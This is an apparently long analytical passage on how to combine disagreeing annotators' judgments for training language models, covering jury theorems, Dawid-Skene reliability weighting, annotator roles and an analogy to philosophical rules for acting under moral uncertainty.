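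Voting can still help when errors overlap. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same AI model. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them, because 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) compares majority votes among eleven language models with human labels on four text-sorting tasks. The vote did best at assigning encyclopedia summaries to 14 categories, scoring 0.987 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Both results come from software sorting items into defined categories, so they support voting on factual tasks more than on human preferences.

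Annotators' errors may well be independent if we consider one pair of answers at a time and take whatever is misleading about that pair as given. But then competence has to hold for every pair, and it fails on the misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between the two premises, and presents a weaker theorem that avoids it. Suppose annotators are each right 70% of the time on nine items in ten, and 30% of the time on the tenth. One annotator is right on 66% of items overall, and a panel of five on 77%. As the panel grows, its accuracy rises towards 90% but never exceeds it, because the labels on misleading items become almost always wrong.

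### Facts, tastes, morals and unseen harms

The theorem's premises fit factual checks best, provided the annotators know enough. Doctors checking a dose may be right far more than half the time, but laypeople who share a misconception may be right less than half the time, in which case the 40% column of the table applies. A project team can measure its annotators' accuracy by including test items with known answers.

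*OpinionRank* (2021) summarises an earlier result for more than two options as requiring only that the average voter be right more than 1/k of the time, where k is the number of options. That is enough if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, but often they aren't. If 40% of annotators pick the right answer out of three and 50% pick the same wrong answer because of a shared misconception, the wrong answer wins the plurality vote. The version of the theorem that Karge uses avoids this by requiring voters to be more likely, on average, to choose the correct option than any other.

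On questions of taste, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, there is probably no correct answer and so no error to cancel. A project can create a correct answer by asking which tone most users prefer, but the table then describes how larger panels remove minority tastes, by the same arithmetic that removes mistakes. If 40% of users prefer the excited tone, a random panel of five chooses it 31.7% of the time, and a panel of 25 only 15.4%.

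This difficulty also arises outside voting. Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the usual way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model treats comparisons as noisy measurements of one shared truth, an assumption that fails where people have different values or priorities.

It is harder to say whether the theorem applies to moral questions, because philosophers disagree about whether they have correct answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem doesn't require moral facts that are independent of all human opinion. A standard constructed by a society is enough, as long as it existed before the vote and doesn't depend on the result. But someone would still have to show that annotators meet that standard more often than not, and there is no answer key to test them against. People who grew up in the same moral culture are also likely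 to share its mistakes. So a majority might be a good guide to a moral question, but it's hard to see how a project could find out.

The premises fail most clearly when only some annotators can recognise a harm. Suppose members of one group recognise a particular insult 90% of the time and other people recognise it 30% of the time. A majority vote among one member of that group and four other people would identify the insult only 32.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the group member alone.

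Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, connects this case to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position often know things that outsiders miss. He concludes that panels looking for such harms need diversity more than proportional representation. A group with a fifth of the population and a fifth of the votes is still outvoted if nobody else sees the problem.

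These failures are easy to overlook, since the same five people may do well on everything else. But annotators who regularly dissent may simply have misread the guidelines, and the votes alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Even on factual questions, equal votes are best only if the annotators are equally reliable. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the project would do better to ask only the first. The best rule for independent annotators weights each vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the annotator's probability of being right. This gives the first annotator a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the first always outvotes the other two. But projects rarely know how reliable each annotator is.

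Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate annotators' error rates without knowing the true answers. They applied it to patient records, but people now use it widely for crowdsourced labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a model in which each item has one true label, and each annotator has some probability of giving each response for each possible true label. Given the true label, annotators in the model err independently.

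The estimation usually starts from the vote shares and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that item i has true label k:

$$p_i(k) \propto q_k \prod_m e_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

Here q_k is the overall frequency of label k, z_im is the label that annotator m gave to item i, and e_m(j | k) is the chance that annotator m answers j when the truth is k. The other step uses those probabilities to update the label frequencies and the error rates:

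$$e_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Because the method estimates a full table for each annotator, it can correct for someone who says "harmful" too readily as well as for someone who is careless.

When the model's assumptions hold, the gains can be large. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated annotators, some of whom were adversarial. The method recovered the true labels 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority voting, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often without the adversarial annotators. However, the simulation gave every item a true label, so it did not test cases where people legitimately disagree.

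The danger appears in a small example where five annotators label 100 items as harmful or harmless. They all agree on 80, half harmful and half harmless. On the other 20, the same two annotators say "harmful" and the other three say "harmless". The initial vote shares give each disputed item a 40% chance of being harmful. This falls to 7% after one round of the two steps and to 0.03% after a second. The method then treats all 20 items as harmless, and estimates that the two dissenters wrongly call a third of harmless items harmful.

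The votes also fit another explanation, in which the two dissenters are right and the other three miss a third of all harmful items. The method selects the first explanation only because it makes two people unreliable instead of three. So a consistent minority can lose more under reliability weighting than under a simple vote, because it loses the disputed items and its members are also rated as unreliable, which reduces their influence on any other item they judge.

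Simpler scoring methods have a similar problem. De-Marcos and colleagues score each language model by how often it agrees with the majority, and treat a low score as a sign that the model may be an outlier. They argue that this avoids circularity because the consensus comes from all the models, but a model that is usually outvoted gets a low score whether or not it is right. GLAD, a later relative of the Dawid-Skene model, adds a difficulty level for each item so that dissent on a hard item counts less against an annotator, but it still assumes that each item has one true label.

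Another remedy is to fix some of the labels in advance. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on video and sound, used a trusted subset with five independent annotations per item to anchor its Dawid-Skene estimates. This should help identify careless annotators, but it helps less with a disputed harm. Someone has to decide the trusted labels, and if that person misses the same things as the majority, the method will penalise the dissenters with even more confidence.

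### What annotators are there to do

Whether voting is a sensible way to produce a label also depends on why a project consults annotators. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for them.

A project may use annotators to apply its designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time to decide themselves. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. On this view, the correct label is the one the designers would have given, so a project can treat disagreement as noise and use a hard majority label. But the majority is only an estimate of the designers' judgment, so if the designers disagree with all five annotators about an item, they can change the label.

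Annotators may instead provide evidence about something the designers don't know. If that is a fact, such as a dose, Coyne thinks Condorcet's reasoning can justify a hard label. If it is a community's opinion on, say, whether it is offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song, he recommends recording the share on each side, because the designers are trying to learn how opinion is divided.

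Coyne warns that vote shares can be misleading for factual questions. A 60–40 split about a dose, for example, doesn't make each answer partly right. But a hard label doesn't record how close the vote was. The probabilities from a Dawid-Skene model would preserve that information, at least where the model's assumptions hold.

In the remaining role, authority, annotators act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". They decide how the system should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they think the decision is mistaken. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point for this role but says that choosing between a hard label and a vote share needs a further moral argument.

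A project can undermine itself by mixing these roles, for example by claiming that its annotators speak for the public after removing those who disagree with the designers. High agreement between annotators is a good sign if they are estimating a fact, but not if their job is to represent a divided population. Coyne also points out that an instruction to judge whether an answer is "harmless" leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their community's standards or their own. If annotators interpret the instruction differently, a majority vote combines answers to different questions, and the jury theorem doesn't apply to the result.

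Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into parts and collecting each in the way that suits it. Accuracy would call for evidence, and tone for an extension of the designers' judgment. He assigns political controversies to authority, including whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. The designers would still have to decide how much each part counts, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same question about roles.

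### Equal votes

Majority voting also has a democratic defence that does not depend on anyone being right. When people disagree about what to do and nobody has a special claim to decide, giving each person one vote treats them as equals. This is the moral appeal of the anonymity condition in May's theorem. Coyne notes that many people think even the losers have a reason to accept a majority decision, particularly if there are many separate votes and they have a chance to win others.

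An argument against rule by experts gives projects a reason to be careful with reliability weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens are more competent than others, but argues that nobody can establish which ones beyond reasonable doubt, so those without a vote could rightly object. If a statistical model gives an annotator's votes less weight because the annotator dissents too often, that annotator has a similar complaint, though a paid annotator has less at stake than a citizen.

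The defence is weaker if the same people lose every time. In the two-bloc example, the 49 annotators in the smaller bloc lose both comparisons on which the blocs disagree. If the same division runs through the whole dataset, they lose every disagreement. Coyne mentions that some philosophers doubt majority rule for this reason.

A more basic objection is that annotators are rarely an electorate. Citizens vote on decisions that will bind them, or elect people to do so, whereas annotators are often workers hired by a company, and the model's eventual users had no say in choosing them. Bachmann and colleagues observe that the people with a stake in the labels typically do not provide them. They also question whether even those with a stake should all get equal weight, since a system may affect some people much more than others.

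Coyne argues that annotators can have real authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors met neither condition. Recruiting a representative pool would only partly solve the problem if each comparison went to three or five people, who are too few to represent a population.

Soft labels and pooled labels count every annotator equally, as majority voting does. A defender of voting could argue that someone has to choose the labels, and that 40 contractors with equal votes are better than a few researchers deciding alone. This is a reasonable argument for equal weight, but it supports all three methods, so it gives no particular reason to let the larger side decide the whole target.

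## Acting on the most probable view

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces a problem much like that of a developer whose annotators disagree. One solution is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be correct and ignore the others, a rule philosophers have debated since the 1990s. Their debate bears on majority labels because one defence of a winner-take-all target is that the most popular view is most likely to be right.

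### Moral uncertainty and My Favourite Theory

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally, rather than about the facts. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an introductory essay, gives the example of Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He would enjoy the fish curry about twice as much, but he isn't sure whether the suffering of fish matters morally. He is 75% confident that it doesn't, in which case the fish curry is worth 10 and the tofu curry 5. He is 25% confident that it does, in which case the fish curry is worth −90 and the tofu curry still 5.

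Philosophers call these degrees of confidence "credences". Devon's highest credence is in the theory that gives fish no weight, so under My Favourite Theory he should buy the fish curry. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines the rule this way: an option is a conscientious choice if and only if some moral theory permits it and the agent has no higher credence in any other theory.

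The rule goes back to Gracely's *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996). He considers a case in which the most plausible ethical system mildly supports an action and a less plausible one strongly condemns it. Gracely argues that ethical systems differ too deeply for anyone to compare the strength of their verdicts, so the strong condemnation cannot be said to outweigh the mild support. He concludes that people should act on the most defensible system.

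Ted Lockhart named the rule in 2000, and Gustafsson calls the name disparaging. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014, but Gustafsson rejected it in a 2022 paper because of a problem with sequences of choices.

My Favourite Theory is appealing partly because it describes what many people already do. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly, even though they aren't certain. The rule also needs very little information. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but gives no way to compare the sizes of these two differences. The rule can work with a ranking like this. Annotators' orderings have the same limitation, since they show which answer an annotator prefers but not by how much.

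The simple version of the rule handles ties badly. If an agent has equal credence in two theories and may do whatever either permits, he could follow one on Wednesday, then follow the other on Thursday and punish himself for what he did. The rule also has a problem when the favourite theory permits more than one option. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a theory that permits both A and B, and 40% in a theory that permits only A. The rule accepts either option, although A is certainly permissible and B might be wrong.

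Gustafsson and Torpman's version fixes both problems. When theories are tied, the agent is not allowed to follow the one he violated most recently, which stops him from switching back and forth. If the favourite theory permits every option, he turns to the next most credible theory, and so on. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord acknowledge that these changes work, though the rule becomes less simple.

### My Favourite Option

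Suppose an agent has some credence in each of nine moral theories. The favourite, with a credence of 0.2, requires an act that is wrong according to the other eight, which have a combined credence of 0.8. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent should do the act despite estimating an 80% chance that it is wrong. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) attributes a similar point to a 2017 paper by Bogosian, that a judgment based on a single moral theory is unlikely to be right when there is wide disagreement about moral theories.

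My Favourite Option avoids this result by counting support for each option. An option's score is the total credence of all the theories that permit it:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i \,:\, T_i \text{ permits } a} p_i$$

Here p_i is the agent's credence in theory T_i, and the agent chooses the option with the highest score. In the nine-theory case, the act scores 0.2 and refraining scores 0.8, so the agent refrains. The rule also handles the 60–40 case without modification, because A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. Lockhart suggested this rule but ultimately rejected it.

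Someone using My Favourite Theory picks one theory and follows it in every decision, while someone using My Favourite Option adds up the credence behind each option every time. The two rules give the same answer whenever one theory has more than half the credence and permits only one option, as in Devon's case. They can give different answers when no theory has a majority, and in the nine-theory case My Favourite Option looks clearly better. However, it can lead to inconsistent choices over time.

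### From theories to annotators

Several writers have compared moral uncertainty to an election. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat theories as voters and options as candidates to find rules for theories that only rank options. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies a similar idea to AI. For cases where the numbers that different theories assign can't be compared, it proposes "Proportional Say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence and not on the scale of those numbers. It concludes that this principle points to a voting system.

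The comparison can also run in the opposite direction, with annotators' orderings standing for theories and the share of annotators behind each ordering standing for credence. This is an analysis of feedback aggregation, not a claim from the works on moral uncertainty. It gives the following matches:

| Moral uncertainty | Annotators' rankings |
|---|---|
| A moral theory | An ordering of the answers |
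| Credence in a theory | Share of annotators who gave that ordering |
| My Favourite Theory | Use the most common ordering as the target |
| My Favourite Option, choosing among all the options | Plurality vote on the best answer |
| My Favourite Option, choosing between two options at a time | Pairwise majority |

The match with My Favourite Option assumes that each annotator supports only their top-ranked available answer. A moral theory can permit several options, so My Favourite Option is generally closer to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable.

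*Making decisions under moral uncertainty* takes an example from MacAskill that shows how close the match can be. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but she knows that a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can find him guilty, call a retrial or find him innocent. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks these options, from best to worst, as guilty, retrial, innocent. She has 34% credence in common-sense morality, which ranks them retrial, innocent, guilty, and 31% in a duty-based theory, which ranks them innocent, retrial, guilty.

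Julia's case has the same structure as the three-bloc example, with slightly different numbers. In that example, 40 annotators ranked A, B, C, 35 ranked C, B, A, and 25 ranked B, C, A. Here "guilty" replaces A and "retrial" replaces B. Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict. The same is true under My Favourite Option if each theory permits only its top-ranked option, because "guilty" has 35% support and the other two options have 34% and 31%. But theories with a combined credence of 65% rank conviction last. The Borda count favours a retrial, and so would pairwise majority.

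Pairwise majority always returns the largest bloc's ordering if that bloc contains more than half the annotators, because its members alone form a majority on every pair. In the two-bloc example, where 51 annotators rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A, the result is the ordering of the 51, and no change in the other 49 rankings would affect it. Pairwise majority is therefore equivalent to My Favourite Theory for that prompt.

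When no bloc has more than half the annotators, the largest bloc's ordering can still win if enough other annotators agree with it on each pair to form a majority. Suppose 40 annotators rank A, B, C; 30 rank A, C, B; and 30 rank B, A, C. Then A beats B 70–30, B beats C 70–30, and A beats C unanimously, so the largest bloc gets its ordering. In the earlier three-bloc example, pairwise majority instead produces B, C, A, the ordering with the fewest supporters.

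That example also shows that the winner under My Favourite Option depends on which answers are available. With all three available, A wins with the most support. If C is removed, its 35 supporters move to their next choice, B, and B beats A 60–40. A developer who asks annotators to pick the best of three answers can therefore get a different winner from one who asks them to compare two, even if nobody's preferences change.

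The analogy is limited because a moral theory applies to every decision an agent makes, while an ordering covers only the answers to one prompt. Different groups of annotators can supply the most common ordering on different prompts. A closer equivalent of My Favourite Theory would be to find the largest group with a shared outlook and use its labels throughout the dataset. Voting prompt by prompt lets other groups decide some of the labels, unless the same people form the majority every time.

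### The argument behind a winner-take-all target

Developers rarely say why the most popular view should supply the whole target. Some may vote because it is simple, or because they think equal votes are fair. But if the reason is that the most popular view is probably the right one, the argument needs three premises:

1. One of the orderings is correct.
2. The share of annotators who hold an ordering is the probability that it is correct.
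3. One should act on the ordering that is most probably correct.

Together they imply that the most common ordering should be the target. Each is easier to defend in some cases than in others.

My Favourite Theory assumes that one moral theory is correct but the agent doesn't know which. The equivalent assumption for annotators, that one of their orderings is correct, is reasonable for facts, doubtful for tone and disputed for moral questions. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) mostly discusses the lack of an *agreed* moral truth, which doesn't by itself show that there is no moral truth.

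The correct answer may also differ from user to user. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a person who considers nudity wrong and wants their phone to block images of it. They argue that applying a standard of acceptability derived from many other users would violate this person's autonomy. Even a very large majority in favour of showing the images would not be evidence that this person's phone should show them. If annotators disagree for this reason, there is no single correct ordering to find by voting.

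Treating the share of annotators who support a view as the probability that it is correct conflates problems that Baum and Slavkovik distinguish. Their example is a moderation system that has to decide whether to remove a famous war photograph showing a naked child. A single moral view may have to weigh the child's dignity against the picture's historical importance. Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct needs a probability for each view to combine them. If several people disagree about the picture, the input is a set of preferences, which don't come with probabilities. Treating 51% support as a 51% chance of being correct turns a disagreement between people into one person's uncertainty, and the developer needs a reason for doing this.

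One reason to doubt that shares are the same as credences is that recruitment affects shares. Suppose a company replaces two members of the larger bloc in the two-bloc example with two people who share the smaller bloc's view. The split changes from 51–49 to 49–51, and B, C, A becomes the most common ordering. The company hasn't learned anything new about the answers, whereas a reasonable person's credences should change because of evidence or arguments.

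Vote shares are not probabilities, even when annotators are good judges and make independent mistakes, because under the jury theorem a 60% majority is stronger evidence in a larger group. A defender could reply that identifying the most probable ordering doesn't require exact probabilities, only that more support means a higher chance of being correct. This reply is fair when annotators are competent and the pool suits the question, but it doesn't help when most annotators share a misconception or when the result depends on whom the company hired.

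Baum and Slavkovik argue more broadly that combining people's views moves the need for moral judgment rather than removing it, because someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule to use for combining them. In the three-bloc example, the choice of rule determines whether A or B wins, so a developer can't claim that the annotators alone chose the result.

This argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it applies to Borda and soft labels as much as to majority voting, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject using people's views. In the absence of moral consensus, they recommend making a procedure's assumptions explicit and keeping them open to revision. They also think some decisions call for giving particular people special standing, such as a doctor in medical triage, but a developer who counts every annotator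 equally gives no one that standing.

### When the most probable answer is the best choice

Even if one ordering is correct and the shares are probabilities, a developer shouldn't necessarily act on the most probable ordering, because some mistakes may be worse than others.

Let p(t) be the probability that option t is the right one, and let L(a, t) be the cost of choosing a when t is right. The expected cost of choosing a is

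$$E(a) = \sum_t p(t)\, L(a,t)$$

If the right choice costs nothing and every mistake has the same cost c, this becomes

$$E(a) = c\,\big(1 - p(a)\big)$$

Acting on the most probable view minimises expected cost when all mistakes are equally costly (the equal-cost condition). When the costs differ, the most probable option may still be best, but this is not guaranteed.

With two options, it is easy to calculate how probable an option needs to be. Let p be the probability that A is right, c_A the cost of wrongly choosing A, and c_B the cost of wrongly choosing B. Choosing A has the lower expected cost if

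$$p > \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

If wrongly choosing A is as bad as wrongly choosing B, the probability threshold for choosing A is one half, so the more probable option is the better choice. If wrongly choosing A is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and a probability of 51% is too low to justify choosing A.

Devon's choice is a more extreme case. The fish curry is 95 points worse than the tofu curry if fish matter (−90 compared with 5), and only 5 points better if they don't (10 compared with 5). He should therefore be more than 95% confident that fish don't matter for the fish curry to be the better choice, but he is only 75% confident. At that confidence, the expected value of the fish curry is 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15, compared with 5 for the tofu curry.

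This calculation makes sense because both of Devon's theories measure human pleasure on the same scale. Gracely would say that most moral theories share no such scale, and critics of My Favourite Theory have to answer him. But without a common scale, it is just as hard to show that all mistakes are equally bad, so the rule can't be defended on that ground and needs a different defence.

With whole orderings, it is implausible that all wrong answers are equally bad, even without comparing different people's feelings. If the correct ordering is A, B, C, then A, C, B gets one pair wrong and C, B, A gets all three wrong. Choosing the most common ordering minimises expected loss only if these mistakes are equally bad.

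Suppose instead that the cost of a mistake is the number of pairs in the wrong order. In the three-bloc example, A, B, C has a 40% chance of being correct. If C, B, A is correct, which has a 35% chance, A, B, C gets three pairs wrong. If B, C, A is correct, which has a 25% chance, it gets two wrong. The expected number of mistakes for each bloc's ordering is:

| Ordering chosen | Probability that it is entirely correct | Expected pairs in the wrong order |
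|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.55 |
| C, B, A | 35% | 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.45 |
| B, C, A | 25% | 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.15 |

The most probable ordering is the worst of the three by this measure, and the least probable is the best. Pairwise majority returns the least probable ordering here because siding with the majority on a pair minimises the chance of getting that pair wrong. Unless the majorities form a cycle, pairwise majority therefore minimises the expected number of wrong pairs.

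This is an argument for pairwise majority over the most common ordering, at least for someone who accepts that shares are probabilities. But it too assumes that errors are equally bad, since it gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. That may be acceptable if the answers differ only in wording, and a project with thousands of comparisons can't easily estimate how bad each error would be. It is much less acceptable if one pair differs in style and another in whether the answer recommends a dangerous dose.

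A developer also doesn't have to act on a view when labelling the data. The language model must eventually give one answer, but a training target can record several possibilities. If 51% of annotators prefer A on one item and 95% on another, the hard label is "A" for both. Suppose the developer later concludes that wrongly choosing A is twice as bad as wrongly choosing B, so that A needs a probability of at least two-thirds. If the shares are good estimates of probability, the developer could tell from soft labels, but not from hard ones, that only the second item meets this threshold.

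## Objections to following the most probable view, and the replies

The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Its defenders answer, as Gracely did, that nobody can compare the stakes on one moral theory with those on another. Later debate has focused on cases where the rule seems to go wrong even without such comparisons. Some of these cases also count against majority voting among annotators.

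### High stakes on the less likely theory

Gustafsson illustrates the objection with an agent who has credence in two theories, T₁ and T₂, and must choose between two options, here called "risky" and "safe".

| Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5 | 1 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in T₁ and 0.4 in T₂. My Favourite Theory selects the risky option because it ranks higher under T₁. My Favourite Option also selects it, because it has a 60% chance of being right. But the risky option is only 1 point better than the safe option if T₁ is true, and 3 points worse if T₂ is true. Its expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe option. The agent would need more than 75% credence in T₁ for the risky option to have the higher expected value.

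The reply is that this sum adds quantities that may have no common unit. If we multiply T₁'s values by ten, to 50 and 40, only the size of its unit changes. T₁ is still the same moral outlook, but the expected values are now 30.4 for the risky option and 25.6 for the safe one.

Moral theories don't come with an exchange rate between their units of value. Gustafsson's example is total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the average per person. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view has almost no influence, because in a fixed population of a million, a one-unit change in the average changes the total by a million units. Any other rate looks arbitrary. Gustafsson compares this to currencies, whose exchange rates need some basis, though not a single world currency.

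The same question arises when annotators say how strongly they prefer an answer. Suppose three annotators mark answer A as slightly better and two mark B as much better. A wins the vote 3–2. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", as in the weighted loss that Wang and colleagues tested, B wins by 6 points to 3. A defender of the vote can reply that one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so the points mean little.

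This reply is weaker for people than for theories. Annotators read the same guidelines, and a project can have them rate a few shared items to learn who uses the ends of the scale freely. Nearly everyone also agrees that some differences matter more than others, for example that a dangerous dose matters more than a stiff tone. But annotators who know that strong ratings count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Ratings of strength are therefore worth collecting, but a project shouldn't treat them as precise measurements.

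### Splitting one view into several

My Favourite Theory also requires the agent to decide what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe an agent with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people ought to pursue their own interests. Each version of utilitarianism gets 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite theory, and the rule can require an act that the agent is 90% sure is wrong.

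Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a strict test in 2014 to address this problem. Two theories count as versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree.

The philosopher William MacAskill responded with a counterexample. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. An agent might be almost certain of this view without knowing exactly how much more such benefits matter. Suppose he has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2% in utilitarianism. The versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they are separate theories under the strict test. The agent must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. The more equal option is better according to all 98 versions, but under My Favourite Theory he must follow utilitarianism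 and choose the larger total.

Gustafsson thinks this counterexample must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that the agent should do what is most likely to be right. This is My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. If so, there must be a good way to group theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. A critic might instead claim only that a theory with tiny credence should not determine what the agent does. Gustafsson considers this a weaker form of My Favourite Option with the same problems, just as a supermajority requirement makes voting paradoxes rarer without removing them.

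His answer on grouping is not entirely convincing. We can see that the 98 versions belong together for this decision without having a general principle that covers every other case, and My Favourite Theory needs one. Gustafsson adds that if the rule is biased against views with arbitrary details, such as the exact weight on the worse off, the bias may be justified, since arbitrariness is a fault in a theory.

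A similar problem arises when a developer looks for the most common ordering among annotators. In the three-bloc example, grouping people by their complete ordering makes A, B, C the most common, with 40 people. But a developer could reasonably put the 60 people who rank A last into one group, since they disagree only about B and C. This group is the largest, and it prefers C to B by 35 to 25, so the target becomes C, B, A, even though 65 of the 100 annotators prefer B to C.

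The strict test, which requires two people to agree on every comparison they might ever see, would not help, because hardly any two people do. One person might not even agree with her own earlier choices, since people's choices can change within days, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found. The defence about arbitrary details does not carry over either, because an annotator's unusual opinion about which of two bad answers is worse is no reason to discount her first choice.

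Pairwise majority avoids the problem because it never sorts people into groups. My Favourite Option has the same advantage, since splitting a theory into ten versions that all permit an act does not change the total credence that the act is permissible.

### Choices that go in a circle

My Favourite Option has a problem when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose he has 40% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, 30% in one that ranks B above C above A, and 30% in one that ranks C above A above B. Comparing the options two at a time gives a Condorcet cycle within his beliefs: A is more likely to be right than B (70%), B than C (70%), and C than A (60%).

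The cycle can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose the agent starts with A, and each exchange costs a small fee, which is a slight loss according to all three theories. He pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He now has A again but has paid three fees, which is worse than keeping A according to every theory he believes in. Philosophers call such a sequence a value pump.

An agent who follows My Favourite Theory would keep A throughout, because his favourite theory ranks it first. This was a central argument in Gustafsson and Torpman's defence of the rule. The protection fails if the favourite theory's rankings are circular, but Gustafsson attributes this to the theory rather than the rule.

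Philosophers disagree about the force of value-pump arguments. Gustafsson reports that MacAskill and his co-authors question these arguments and point to a proposal on which the agent avoids the loss by regulating his own choices. Gustafsson thinks a very simple form of backward induction, in which the agent works out his last choice first and reasons back from there, is enough to defeat the proposal.

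Nobody can money-pump a preference model in this way, because its scores can't form a cycle, but a company that decides by successive votes is more exposed. Suppose most testers prefer version C of a chatbot to the current version A, then prefer B to C, and then prefer A to B. The company pays for three updates and ends up back at A. Choosing the most common ordering of the three versions would prevent this, but so would Borda or any other rule that gives a single ranking of all three. The risk is therefore a reason to avoid deciding one pair at a time, but only a weak reason to give the largest bloc everything.

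### A plan that is worse on every theory

In 2022 Gustafsson argued that My Favourite Theory has a similar defect. His agent begins with equal credence in T₁ and T₂. He knows that a newly published paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but he doesn't know which. Reading it will raise his credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + e, where e is more than 0 and less than 1/4. The choice he will face also depends on the paper:

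| The paper supports | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports, T₁ or T₂, becomes his favourite and ranks the risky option first. My Favourite Theory therefore requires him to choose the risky option in either case.

Now consider this plan before the agent has read the paper, on the assumption that T₁ is true. He thinks each theory is equally likely to gain support, but if T₁ is true, support for T₁ is somewhat more likely:

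$$P(\text{supports } T_1 \mid T_1) = \frac{P(T_1 \mid \text{supports } T_1)\,P(\text{supports } T_1)}{P(T_1)} = \frac{(1/2+e)(1/2)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{2}+e$$

The expected value of always taking the risky option, if T₁ is true, is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+e\right)\times 5 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-e\right)\times 1 = 3 + 4e$$

Always taking the safe option is worth 4. The risky plan is worth 3 + 4e, which is less than 4 because e is less than 1/4. If e is 0.1, for example, the risky plan is worth 3.4. The result is the same under T₂ because the two theories' values mirror each other. The agent can therefore be certain that the safe plan has the higher expected value whichever theory is true, but My Favourite Theory requires the risky plan.

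The usual reply to the stakes objection doesn't work here, although the numbers are similar, because this argument never compares a unit of T₁'s value with a unit of T₂'s. When we assume that T₁ is true, the 5, the 1 and the 4 are all T₁'s own values, and the calculation for T₂ uses only T₂'s values.

An agent could avoid the bad plan by choosing a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it. At that point, T₁ favours taking the risk only if the paper supports T₁, and T₂ favours taking it only if the paper supports T₂, so neither theory permits taking it in both cases. Gustafsson objects that this agent would have to ignore the moral evidence in the paper. It is also unclear why a plan made before reading the paper should govern what the agent does afterwards.

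It may seem odd that the content of a philosophy paper determines which choice the agent faces, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which an unrelated chance event determines it. The safe option is worth 6 on both theories, and a risky option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. On each theory, following My Favourite Theory has an expected value of 5 + 3e, while always playing safe has a value of 6. Always playing safe is therefore better whenever e is less than 1/3.

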